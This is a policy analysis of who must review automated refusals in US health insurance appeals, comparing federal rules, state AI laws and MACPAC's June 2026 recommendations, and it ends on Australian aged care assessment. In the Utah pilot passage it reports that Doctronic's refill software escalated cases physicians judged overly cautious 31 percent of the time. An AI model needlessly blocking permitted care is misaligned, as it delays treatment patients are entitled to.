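The fourth case is a woman with MS who appeals against an award of one hour of home help a day. On about 20 days a month one hour is enough, and on the other 10 she needs five. She therefore needs about 70 hours a month, and the award gives her 30. Any clerk can do this sum once everyone accepts the figures. Whether she needs five hours on a bad day is a judgement about function, which an occupational therapist who has watched her move can make better than a physician who has read her scans. No clinician can settle whether the programme lets her save hours from good days for bad ones. If it spreads the 70 hours evenly, she gets two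 hours and twenty minutes a day, which is more than she needs on good days and less than half of what she needs on bad ones.

### How a diagnosis code can hide a clinical question

*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a request that looks administrative, in which a physician asks for a CT scan of the blood vessels for a patient with chest discomfort. An AI tool estimates a 52 percent probability that the cause is acid reflux and an 18 percent probability that it is muscle or joint pain. The other 30 percent is split among three dangerous causes: a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart (18 percent), a clot in the lung (8 percent) and a tear in the aorta (4 percent). The insurer covers the scan if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2 percent.

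If the office enters the code for reflux, the most likely diagnosis, a rule based only on the code will deny the request, because people with reflux face a risk of 0.1 percent. But this patient may instead have one of three dangerous conditions. Multiplying the risk of each possible cause by its probability and adding the results gives 5.57 percent, nearly all of it from those three, so the request meets the insurer's test.

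A rule that uses all five probabilities can still wrongly refuse a request if it requires a serious cause to be more likely than not, because the probability of one is only 30 percent. Humpherys and Jones suggest that requests listing only some diagnoses also report the combined probability of the unlisted causes and the range of their risks. If that probability is 30 percent and the risks run from 10 to 50 percent, the insurer can calculate that the total risk is between 3.1 and 15.1 percent and approve the request.

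The numbers are invented, and the illness is acute. The method is also less suited to chronic illness because it assumes that everyone with a given diagnosis faces the same risk. Ruth's code, for example, also covers people who have never needed bowel surgery. Humpherys and Jones warn that when this assumption fails, their calculation can do worse than a well-chosen label.

### Three positions on who should decide

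One position is that a clinician must decide every refusal. The best argument for it is that administrative files can contain clinical questions, and insurers classify their own refusals. If only "clinical" refusals go to a clinician, an insurer can avoid the review by choosing another label, and insurers already give most refusals another label. In June 2026, MACPAC recommended a narrower version, in which a person with appropriate expertise would authorise every Medicaid refusal based on medical necessity, including those that software proposes.

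The usual objection to requiring clinician review is that a physician has nothing to add when a plan doesn't cover hearing aids for anyone, and that time spent on such cases leaves less for difficult ones. Cost is a weaker objection to MACPAC's version. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the recommendation would not affect direct federal Medicaid spending, and the states and plans that MACPAC interviewed said they already had people review these denials.

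In June 2025, nearly 50 US insurers publicly made a similar commitment as part of a set of promises about prior authorization. In *Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization*, their trade group, AHIP, promises that medical professionals will continue to review all "non-approved requests based on clinical reasons" and calls this "a standard already in place". KFF Health News also pointed out that this promise describes existing practice. CMS (2025) describes it as review of "all clinical denials", while the American Medical Association (AMA) describes review by a "licensed and qualified clinician", which is more specific than AHIP's "medical professionals".

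Under any of these wordings, the promise depends on who decides whether a reason is clinical. It covers the first request rather than the appeal, and "review" could mean anything from reading the whole file to glancing at a recommendation. The other promises may matter more to patients, because a patient whose drug no longer needs approval doesn't have to appeal. Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%* reports an April 2026 industry survey in which insurers counted 6.5 million fewer prior authorizations.

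Mello and colleagues take a second position, that software should approve the clear cases and send everything else to a clinician, who should work without an AI-written summary even if that saves less time. They assume that most requests deserve approval. Medicare Advantage plans approved over 93 percent of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Automation could therefore handle most of the work and free reviewers for complex cases.

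This argument is weaker for appeals, because every appealed case has already been denied once. Some are still easy, such as those where a missing document has since arrived. But "everything else" would include contract exclusions and files that are still incomplete, and a clinician can do little with either. The design could also leave patients with complicated conditions waiting longest, because software that learned from past approvals will recognise common histories more readily than that of a patient with three illnesses and an unusual drug.

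A third position is to use clinicians only where stated criteria call for them, because human review takes time and clinicians disagree with each other. There is good evidence of this disagreement, some of it from chronic illness. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, a 2026 study of foot ulcer prevention in diabetes, five experts independently judged 20 cases. All five chose the same risk category and screening frequency in every case. They agreed unanimously on whether and how to refer the patient in only 11 cases, and in five cases they split three to two. This pattern fits the sorting above, since the experts diverged only when they had to decide what to do.

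Agreement looks worse in disability assessment. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* had doctors check the quality of colleagues' reports on whether people could work. Their agreement on the main criterion was 0.39 on a scale where 0.7 counts as good.

Disagreement among clinicians does not make the software right. Software can apply the same mistake to every similar file, and that consistency makes the mistake harder to see. If five clinicians split three to two, the case may only be close, which is a reason for a second opinion. Criteria for sending appeals to a clinician also depend on what is in the file. A rule that refers patients with earlier drug reactions will miss any patient whose reaction nobody recorded.

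If the criteria-based system sends every refusal that rests on a judgement about illness or function to a clinician, it differs from Mello and colleagues' proposal mainly in how it treats missing papers and contract exclusions. Clerks can handle those, provided that someone other than the original decision-maker checks a sample for hidden clinical questions. When the sorter can't tell whether an appeal raises a clinical question, a clinician should see it.

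### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

All three positions can allow software to approve requests, which assumes that a wrong approval does less harm than a wrong refusal. This is usually true in insurance. A patient who is wrongly refused goes without care unless she appeals, and few people do. When a request is wrongly approved, the insurer pays for unnecessary care, but a treating clinician has asked for that care and can still stop it.

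Wrong approvals still waste money, and unnecessary treatment can injure people. MACPAC cites estimates of wasteful US health spending that range from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year. Wrong approvals are also harder to discover than wrong denials because nobody appeals against them, so an insurer that automates approvals has to check a sample itself. The asymmetry between wrong denials and wrong approvals is probably weakest in home care programmes with fixed budgets, where giving one person an unneeded hour may take an hour from someone else.

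The asymmetry also shrinks when no other clinician supports the approval. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing software that renews prescriptions itself. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the software covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A wrongly approved renewal could leave a patient on a drug that has become unsafe for her. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the state's medical licensing board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that a physician reviews every refill in the first phase.

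Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Agreement rises to 97 percent under a lenient test that counts a renewal as right if either of two physicians accepts it. When the software escalated a case on clinical grounds instead of renewing, physicians thought it overly cautious 31 percent of the time. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements, though the state has started an independent review. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more, which would reduce needless escalations but could also increase the share of recommended renewals that the first physician does not accept, which was 9 percent in the pilot.

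Partial approvals should be treated as refusals. MACPAC's recommendation covers any decision to authorise less than the requested amount, duration or scope. If a doctor requests twelve months of a drug and software approves only three, it has refused nine months of treatment. A system that is said to "only approve" requests should not be able to do this.

### Accuracy and accountability

People want a clinician in the process for two reasons. The first is accuracy. MACPAC expects expert reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, which is reasonable but untested. Relying on Mello and colleagues, MACPAC reports that no study has compared rates of wrongful denial with and without automation. Insurers have not published the data that could help settle the question.

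The other reason is accountability. Someone should be able to explain the refusal, answer the treating clinician's objections, change the result and face consequences for a careless decision. This reason would apply even if software made fewer mistakes than people. Accountability does not always require a clinician, since a manager can answer for how a plan interprets its contract.

For judgements about illness and function, the two reasons can't be separated, because a person who answers for such a judgement has to understand it well enough to defend or reverse it. A reviewer who can't tell whether the software is right takes the blame for its errors without preventing any. These appeals therefore need a clinician for both reasons, while appeals about paperwork and exclusions need only a named person with authority to correct the result.

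### How models compared with clinicians in 2026

The best-known comparison of a model with physicians, published by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues in *Science* in April 2026, used real patients from a hospital emergency department. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, against 55 percent for physicians. A co-author told Michigan Public that the model handled the department's "messy real-world data".

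*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) objects that clinicians had written those records, so they had already asked the right questions and organised the answers. This objection is serious for software that talks to patients directly, but less so for appeals, where a human reviewer also works from clinicians' notes. The larger limitation is that identifying an acute illness is a different task from judging whether someone with a known illness still needs a drug.

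*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It covers multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that patients may live with for many years, and uses records from a Munich hospital, with a median of 55 documents per patient. Two oncologists independently answered each question about a patient's record, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The best system, which planned its searches and read the record in steps, matched the experts' answers 79.6 percent of the time over 469 questions. It scored 86.1 percent on simple look-ups but 65.1 percent on questions that required it to apply criteria across several documents and dates, the type most like coverage review.

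The system's error rate was 12.2 percent, close to the 13.6 percent rate at which the experts disagreed with each other. But the haematologist classed 33 of the system's errors as clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' disagreements. In another 11 cases the system was right and the experts' agreed answer was wrong. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that the hospital could run on its own computers. It was already well behind the best models at the time.

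Finding the evidence seems to be a large part of the difficulty. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,500 decisions from real pregnancy records. The best model answered 79.1 percent correctly when given the relevant evidence, and 68.7 percent when it had to find the evidence in the full history. After getting one decision wrong, most models were more likely to get a later decision about the same patient wrong. The models were small or inexpensive, and the histories covered a median of 184 days, so this is not evidence on chronic illness. But if the pattern holds over longer periods, a patient who renews every year could have their record misread in the same way each time.

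*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the insurer's side of the work. The agents used simulated insurance and clinic software and a handbook of 1,290 documents to take requests through to a decision. The best agent completed 41.3 percent of the insurer-review tasks. An agent also failed a task if it skipped a required step or wrote an inadequate note, so this figure is not the share of correct coverage decisions. Across all the tasks, which included clinic requests and care management, clinical reasoning errors caused 35 percent of failures and invented facts less than 1 percent. The typical mistake was to see the right evidence but misapply the criteria. The test has no strong human baseline, and its agents ran on models from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones very probably do better.

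None of these studies compared models with clinicians on appeals about chronic illness. Researchers have tried to predict appeal outcomes, but the *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* acknowledges that those outcomes often depend on medical records and billing codes that its models did not have.

### What better models would change

Better models should make it much cheaper for insurers to read a long file properly. *Privacy-Preserving Local Language Models for Longitudinal Data Retrieval in Chronic Dermatologic Disease* (2026) reports that even a small model on a hospital's own computers could retrieve earlier biologic use and flare frequency from years of notes on pemphigus, a chronic blistering disease. An insurer could use a stronger model to find an old methotrexate prescription or a billing code that contradicts the notes, and then approve many appeals without human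 review.

Models may also improve at recognising when they have too little information to decide. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models identified the information as insufficient in 5.2 percent of cases with a complete history, and in only 13.8 percent when they had a fifth of the information. If that weakness disappears and models outperform clinicians on real appeals, accuracy could eventually become an argument against clinician review. One of MACPAC's interviewees predicted this, and MACPAC wants regulators to re-examine the rules regularly as the technology improves.

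In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a clinician named "how well the patient is" as a common challenge in extracting information from records, and participants noted that different projects might resolve conflicting notes differently. A better model could interview the patient to fill gaps in the record, but someone would still have to decide how conflicting notes should be resolved.

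Better prediction can even do harm if a model learns from an insurer's past decisions, because it will repeat the wrongful refusals more reliably. Somebody also has to decide how many unnecessary approvals to accept to prevent one wrongful refusal, and the insurer and its patients have different interests in that choice.

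## What the law requires in health insurance appeals

US law limits that choice for insurers by requiring a clinician at two points. Under the refusal duty, a clinician usually has to examine a request before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Under the appeal duty, if the patient appeals, the insurer has to involve a different clinician with expertise suited to the case. An insurer can meet one duty and breach the other. For example, a plan whose physicians read every file before refusing care still breaches the appeal duty if the physician who signed a refusal also decides the appeal.

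Recent state laws on AI mostly concern the refusal duty. The federal wording of the appeal duty is older and does not mention software. Both duties vary with the type of insurance, so two patients with the same disease who are refused the same drug may be entitled to different kinds of reviewer.

### Medicare Advantage

If a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it (42 CFR 422.566(d), reproduced on FindLaw). The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted US licence and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The regulation treats ending an approved course of treatment early as the same kind of decision as refusing a new request. This matters in chronic illness, where disputes are often about whether care should continue.

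CMS's *Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2023) raised the standard for reviewers' expertise. The American Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes CY 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2023) describes the new requirement as expertise in the medical discipline relevant to the requested service. The earlier wording, which still appears in FindLaw's copy of the regulation dated January 2025, required only "sufficient medical and other expertise". The 2023 rule also stops plans from refusing a Medicare-covered service under internal criteria that traditional Medicare doesn't apply, and makes a prior authorization valid for an entire course of treatment.

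The rules for appeals are stricter than those for initial decisions. Someone who took no part in the initial decision must decide the appeal, and if the plan refused coverage for lack of medical necessity, that person must be a physician. A nurse or pharmacist who could lawfully review the initial refusal therefore can't decide the appeal. *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations*, 42 CFR 422.590(h), requires the physician to have expertise in the field of medicine appropriate for the services at issue, though she does not always have to share the treating physician's specialty.

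Another regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(c), lists what a plan must base any medical necessity decision on, at either stage. According to eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the list includes the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. Medical history includes functional status, so a plan can't treat a patient's ability to wash or walk as irrelevant to medical necessity.

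Plans may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must publish the added criteria with the evidence and reasoning behind them. A secret cut-off on a prediction score would violate this requirement. If a plan adds criteria to interpret a general Medicare provision, it must also show that the clinical benefits are "highly likely to outweigh any clinical harms", including harm from delayed care.

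CMS applied these principles to software in guidance from 2024. According to MACPAC's summary, a plan may use an algorithm to help with a decision but can't refuse care solely because of a prediction. The plan also can't use AI to shift its coverage criteria over time. A system that is repeatedly retrained on recent decisions could shift those criteria without anyone intending it.

A Medicare Advantage plan has 30 calendar days to decide a standard appeal about care the patient has not yet had, and 72 hours for an urgent one. If it upholds any part of the refusal, it must send the file to an independent review entity, even if the patient doesn't request it, according to HHS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*. The plan must also send the file if it misses the deadline, because that counts as upholding the refusal. For Medicare's separate drug benefit, the Code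 of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the independent reviewer of a medical necessity refusal to be a physician with appropriate expertise.

### Medicaid managed care

Most states pay private plans to run much of their Medicaid coverage. Under 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), only someone with appropriate expertise in the patient's medical, behavioural health or long-term care needs may refuse a request or approve less than the patient asked for. That person need not be a physician. For example, an occupational therapist could be qualified to decide a request from a woman with MS who needs more home help on bad days.

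Under 42 CFR 438.406(b)(2), as published by FindLaw, an appeal can't be decided by anyone who took part in an earlier decision or by a subordinate of such a person. A medical director therefore can't hand an appeal of her own denial to someone who reports to her. If the appeal concerns medical necessity, the reviewer must have clinical expertise that the state deems appropriate "in treating the enrollee's condition or disease".

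Medicare Advantage rules require the reviewer to have expertise in a field appropriate for the service, while Medicaid rules require expertise in treating the patient's disease. Rheumatologists prescribe some of the same biologics for arthritis that gastroenterologists prescribe for Crohn's disease. If Ruth had a Medicare Advantage plan, the insurer could at least argue that a rheumatologist has the right expertise for her drug. That argument would be much weaker under Medicaid, because rheumatologists don't normally treat Crohn's. The Medicaid wording better protects a patient who has an unusual illness and needs a common drug, though a state can weaken that protection by interpreting "appropriate" expertise broadly.

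Some people have both Medicare and Medicaid through a single integrated plan. The rule for these plans, 42 CFR 422.629(k) (republished on CustomsMobile), uses both standards. The reviewer needs expertise in the field appropriate for the services before the plan refuses them, while the reviewer on appeal needs expertise in treating the patient's condition and must know both programmes' coverage criteria. Reviewers must also consider everything the patient submits, even if the plan didn't have it for the initial decision. For Ruth, that would include the late colonoscopy report and the old letter about azathioprine.

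Oklahoma has gone further than the federal rule. The Oklahoma Health Care Authority's *External medical review and clinical expertise*, revised in September 2024, requires the state's Medicaid plans to use medical review staff for appeals against refusals and forbids "any automated claim review software or other automated functionality" in those appeals. Taken literally, this would even stop a reviewer from using software to find an old prescription in a long file, which would help a chronically ill patient. The state offers no external medical review of these appeals, so the outcome depends heavily on the plan's own reviewer.

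### Employer plans and external review

A federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs private employers' health plans. The Labor Department's claims regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, does not require a clinician to make the initial decision, even when a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. In that case, the plan must explain the clinical judgement or offer to explain it free of charge.

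A fiduciary, a person or company with legal responsibility for the plan, decides the appeal. The fiduciary can't be the person who made the initial decision, or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. If the refusal rested even partly on medical judgement, the fiduciary must consult a health professional with appropriate training and experience in the relevant field. This professional can't be someone the plan consulted about the refusal, or that person's subordinate.

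In an employer plan, the clinician may only give advice. A fiduciary with no medical training can hear that Ruth would probably relapse without her drug and still uphold the refusal, although a refusal that went against the plan's own medical advice would be hard to defend later. KFF notes that the Affordable Care Act built on ERISA's rules to set minimum standards for appeals across private insurance. ERISA also requires a "full and fair" review, but as of May 2026 the Labor Department had not said how that applies to AI.

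The same Act gave people with private coverage a right to external review if the refusal involves medical judgement. An accredited independent review organisation looks at the case afresh, and its decision binds the insurer. The organisation must have no conflict of interest, and a plan can't reward it for upholding refusals. The model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which supplied the minimum standards for state systems, requires reviewers to have recent experience treating the same or a similar condition. The best-qualified reviewer may therefore see a case only at the last stage of appeal, which few patients reach.

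### The duties side by side

| Coverage | Before a medical refusal | Who decides the appeal | Expertise on appeal | Independence on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other suitable professional reviews the decision | A physician, if the refusal was for medical necessity | The field appropriate for the service | No part in the initial decision |
| Medicaid managed care | A person with expertise in the patient's needs decides | A person with clinical expertise, if the refusal was for medical necessity | Treating the patient's condition, as the state determines | No part in any earlier decision, and not a subordinate of anyone who had one |
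| Employer plan | No clinician required | A fiduciary, who must consult a clinician on medical judgements | The field of medicine involved | New fiduciary and new clinician, neither a subordinate of those involved before |
| External review of private insurance | Not applicable | An independent review organisation | Under the model law, recent experience of the same or a similar condition | No conflict of interest, and not bound by the insurer's findings |

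The independence rules apply only to people. Suppose the same program summarises Ruth's file for the physician who refuses her drug and later for the physician who decides her appeal. If the summary omits her pancreatitis both times, neither physician will know that azathioprine is unsafe for her. The insurer can still plausibly claim to have met the independence requirement, because it used two different physicians, neither subordinate to the other. Oklahoma's ban prevents this, but it also rules out useful software. A narrower rule could require the appeal reviewer to work from the original records, or from a summary that a different system produced.

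### State laws on AI

MACPAC counted seven states that had passed laws on automation in prior authorization by December 2025, six of which required a human to review refusals. Another seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary from a company that runs health insurance conferences. One of these seven, Illinois, already had a law on refusals. Its new law takes effect in 2028 and mainly concerns insurers that cut a doctor's payment by changing the billing code. The table covers the other six states' laws and two earlier ones from California and Arizona.

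| Law | Takes effect | Clinician's part in a refusal | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | Only a physician or other competent licensed professional may decide medical necessity | Software must use the patient's own clinical information |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Only licensed professionals may refuse on medical grounds | Annual reports on refusals made with the aid of AI |
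| Arizona HB 2175 | July 1, 2026 | A medical director must review each medical refusal individually, using independent medical judgement | The director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the final decision | Written reasons that name the criteria |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | The published summaries describe no specific sign-off | Decisions must rest on the patient's history, and insurers certify compliance every year |
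| Colorado HB 1139 | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional must review a medical refusal before it goes out | Regular accuracy audits |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A licensed provider must review and approve a refusal | No coverage decision based solely on software |
| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | A health professional must use independent medical judgement | Disclosure of AI use to the state, providers and patients |

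Lawyers at Holland & Knight wrote a second summary, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), which is useful for the exact wording of several of these laws. It lists Georgia's law as SB 544 rather than SB 444, so anyone looking for the text should check both numbers.

These laws differ in what they count as AI. Of the earlier ones, California's, Illinois's and Texas's cover systems that run on fixed rules, but Maryland's and Nebraska's do not. Insurers and patient advocates disagree about which approach is better. Some of the people MACPAC interviewed worried that a broad definition would subject simple clinical algorithms to heavy regulation. Advocates replied that simple algorithms also cause harm, and one had found a coding error in a state's prior authorization algorithm that led to refusals for many people. The advocates have the stronger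 case, because fixed rules are the most common kind of automation in Medicaid and patients lose the same care whichever kind of software is used to refuse it.

Most of the laws were written for the initial decision, and almost all of them focus on utilization review, according to KFF. Whether they also apply when an insurer upholds a refusal on appeal depends on how each state defines an adverse determination. An insurer could therefore face an explicit AI rule for the refusal but only older rules that don't mention AI for the appeal. A Louisiana bill would have applied to external reviewers too. RISE's summer 2026 list does not include Louisiana among the states that have passed such a law or the two it names with bills pending.

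Maryland already required insurers to report whether software played a part in a refusal. Under a 2026 law, they have had to report these figures every quarter since June 1, and the state's Insurance Commissioner can investigate an insurer if its refusals rise significantly. The law doesn't help Ruth's own appeal, but the reports could show whether refusals of biologics rose after her insurer installed new software.

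### A clinician who signs the machine's draft

The wording of these laws matters most when a clinician is involved in a decision but does very little. Suppose software processes Ruth's file, finds no evidence of active disease and drafts a refusal. A physician at the insurer reads the two-paragraph draft and signs it without opening any of her records.

A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal, as in Iowa, may not stop the physician from simply approving the software's decision. The insurer can argue that the refusal rested on both the software and her approval. Ruth can answer that the physician added nothing, so the software was in substance the only basis. A court might agree with Ruth, but she would have to prove what the physician did. Iowa and Washington supplement this ban with rules about who must make the decision. Iowa gives the final decision to a qualified reviewer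 or clinical peer, and Washington allows only licensed professionals to refuse care on medical grounds. However, the summaries of both laws describe no minimum for what that person has to read.

Georgia's "review and approval" standard requires slightly more, because a physician who signed the draft without reading it would have approved it but not reviewed it. The physician in the example did read the draft. The law requires her to review the adverse determination, and an insurer could argue that the draft is the determination. Georgia also expressly allows AI to participate in decision-making. Under RISE, the software's output may not supersede a clinical peer's judgement, but that helps Ruth only if the physician formed her own judgement. Colorado's requirement that a professional review the refusal before it goes out has the same weakness.

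Utah and Arizona require "independent medical judgment", a standard that is much harder to satisfy with just a signature. Silverboard and colleagues describe Utah's version as judgment separate from AI recommendations and not dictated by them. A physician who knows the case only through the software's draft has no separate basis for a judgment, so on a natural reading she breaks the law. Arizona's ban on relying solely on someone else's recommendation supports the same reading. Violations are hard to prove, however, because a physician who studied the file for half an hour and agreed with the software would sign the same letter.

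Compliance is easiest to check under California's law, because it requires the professional to decide by reviewing and considering specific evidence: the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. If the insurer's system records that the physician opened no documents, she will find it hard to claim that she considered them. She might say that the draft summarised the history for her, and the statute doesn't explicitly rule out a summary. But an insurer that relies on this argument risks a court deciding that a machine's summary can't replace the history itself.

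Alabama's law, as the two summaries describe it, instead regulates what information the decision is based on. Software that used Ruth's own records rather than group data could comply even if the physician barely looked at the result.

The federal rules differ in the same way over what a clinician must do. In Medicare Advantage, a professional must *review* a refusal, but a physician must *make* the decision on appeal. An employer plan only has to *consult* a clinician. The Medicare Advantage list of required evidence binds the plan as a whole, so a plan might argue that its software considered the clinical notes on its behalf. That argument is weaker on appeal because a physician must make the decision personally.

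An insurer that operates in several states has little reason to design a separate review process for each state's wording. If its reviewers read the records that California lists and write down their own reasons, as Utah's standard implies, they will very probably satisfy the weaker wordings too. The insurer still has to handle each state's disclosures and reports separately.

### What MACPAC recommended in June 2026

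No federal Medicaid rule explicitly prohibits software from denying care. The managed care regulation requires "an individual" to make the decision, which implies a human, but it was not written with software in mind. In June 2026, MACPAC made four recommendations, two on who makes the decision and two on disclosure.

Under the first proposal, CMS guidance on the existing managed care rule would require a person with appropriate expertise to authorise every refusal based on medical necessity. Each refusal would also have to reflect the individual patient's needs. Plans could still use software to sort and approve requests or to help human reviewers.

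Guidance of this kind would clarify the rule but might also make it look narrower. The regulation covers "any decision to deny a service authorization request", while the recommendation covers only determinations of medical necessity. A plan could read the guidance as permission to let software deny requests on other grounds, so CMS would do well to state that the broader wording still applies.

When a state runs Medicaid itself and pays providers directly, an arrangement called fee-for-service, no federal rule requires refusals to come from someone with expertise. To close this larger gap, MACPAC's second recommendation is that CMS add the managed care standard to 42 CFR 440.230. Clinicians already review refusals in the fee-for-service programmes MACPAC interviewed that use automation, but MACPAC could not establish that they do so in every state.

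The other two recommendations respond to how little states know about their plans' software. No state in the interviews had or planned a way to collect data on automation in prior authorization, and some expected to notice it only if refusal rates changed sharply. The outside organisations that review Medicaid plans' quality don't have to assess whether refusals were clinically appropriate. MACPAC therefore asks CMS to show states how to use their existing inspections and annual reports for this purpose. It also asks states to use their contracts to require plans to disclose automation, including how they test and oversee it.

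MACPAC's study excluded appeals and the use of automation to define clinical criteria, and its recommendations don't cover either. They would clarify who may refuse a request under 42 CFR 438.210 but leave the appeal rule, 42 CFR 438.406, unchanged. Under them, a plan could fully disclose the software behind its refusals without disclosing anything about the software that summarises appeals. A state that is already rewriting its contracts could easily ask about both.

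MACPAC only advises, so its recommendations don't bind a plan until CMS or a state acts on them. States have the most freedom to act because they can change their contracts with plans without waiting for CMS.

### Plans and refusals outside the rules

State insurance law mostly doesn't apply to employers that pay claims themselves, and KFF expects that ERISA would override state AI laws on claims review for their plans too. If Ruth's employer funded its own plan, Maryland's requirement that a physician make clinical refusals would not apply, and no federal rule would offer similar protection until she appealed. Software could lawfully issue her initial refusal, subject to the employer's general duty to run the plan in its members' interests, which courts have rarely enforced in health plans.

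The insurer that administers an employer's plan may use the same reviewers for all its customers, so some employees will benefit from state rules that don't bind their plan. But they have no right to this treatment, and the employer or administrator can change the arrangement.

Medicare Advantage plans are also largely exempt from the state laws, but this leaves only a small gap in protection because the federal requirements are at least as strict as most of the state ones.

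The other large gap is that, according to KFF, the state laws don't necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether the plan excludes a type of care. Insurers don't label most refusals as clinical, so these laws may require no clinician for most refusals, including one that rejects Ruth's renewal as incomplete.

In Medicare Advantage, the duties apply to decisions about medical necessity "or any substantively equivalent term", so a plan can't avoid them by relabelling a refusal "not clinically appropriate". The phrase doesn't cover refusals for missing documents.

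Several appeal rules apply to clinical questions even if the insurer labelled the refusal as administrative. ERISA requires consultation with a health care professional if the refusal rested "in whole or in part" on medical judgement, and private external review depends on whether the case involves such judgement. Medicaid's rule covers any appeal that involves clinical issues, and OHCA repeats that test in Oklahoma's version. Under these rules, Ruth's refusal for an incomplete file can still reach a clinician once her gastroenterologist argues that the existing records prove the drug is working. But she has to appeal first, and the person who first sorts her appeal has to recognise the clinical question in it.

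### Federal preemption of state AI laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. ERISA already preempts state law for employers that fund their own plans. The Trump administration wants Congress to preempt state AI laws much more widely, which could remove some of the protections in the table above.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget law. In July 2025 the administration recommended in its AI Action Plan that AI-related federal funds be withheld from states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In 2026 the administration published a framework in which it asked Congress to replace "cumbersome" state laws with national standards.

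The same framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. It does not specifically address health insurance, so it is unclear whether a law like Utah's would count as cumbersome AI regulation or as ordinary consumer protection. In May 2026, KFF described how far federal preemption extends in this area as an open question. States continued to legislate, and Georgia enacted its law that month.

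An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so either the task force has to persuade a court that federal law already overrides the statute, or Congress has to pass a new law. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute doesn't displace state insurance regulation unless it specifically relates to insurance. A preemption law about AI in general might therefore leave these state laws in force, though Congress could prevent that by naming insurance in the text. Unless a court or Congress overrides the state laws first, insurers in Colorado, Georgia and Utah have to comply with them from January 1, 2027.

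Federal preemption of state AI laws would not change the federal duties in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid or employer plans. It would also be less likely to remove state rules that don't mention AI. For example, Maryland's long-standing requirement that a physician make clinical refusals applies whether a nurse or a language model wrote the draft. A legislature worried about preemption could also write its protections without mentioning AI.

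## Clinicians in disability benefit and aged care appeals

Health insurance law mostly tries to have a clinician review the software's output before coverage is refused. Disability benefits and publicly funded care follow other rules, which differ widely in how much power they give clinicians to change a result that is clinically wrong. Australia took that power away from the people who assess older Australians for home care. The United States gives it to a judge, whom clinicians advise. In the United Kingdom, a doctor has a vote on the appeal tribunal.

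| Stage | Australia: home care | US: Social Security disability | UK: Personal Independence Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial decision | An assessor enters answers, and software sets the funding level and priority | A state examiner, with a medical or psychological consultant | A benefits official, using a health professional's report |
| First review | The health department reconsiders under the same rules | A different examiner and consultant | Another benefits official |
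| Independent appeal | A tribunal that applies the same rules | A judge, who may call a medical expert | A judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability |
| Who may change the result on clinical grounds | Nobody, if the answers are correct and the dispute is about ongoing home support | The consultants at the first two stages, then the judge | Officials at the first two stages, then the whole tribunal |

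### What Australian assessors enter and what software sets

Support at Home pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering for older people living at home. It began on November 1, 2025, alongside a new Aged Care Act. An assessor visits or phones the applicant, asks about health, mobility and circumstances, and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), as Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Some assessors are nurses or allied health professionals such as occupational therapists. Others, who handle simpler cases, are not clinicians.

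The IAT contains 11 clinically validated questionnaires and tests, and assessors use those that apply. The version being trialled in 2023 included a mobility index, tests of memory and thinking, a depression scale and two incontinence scales, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law.

An algorithm then sets the applicant's funding classification: ineligible, a programme of basic help, or one of eight Support at Home levels. It has three layers. The first covers what she can do, the second covers how far existing help meets her needs, and the third adds "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than that of someone with the same abilities and help.

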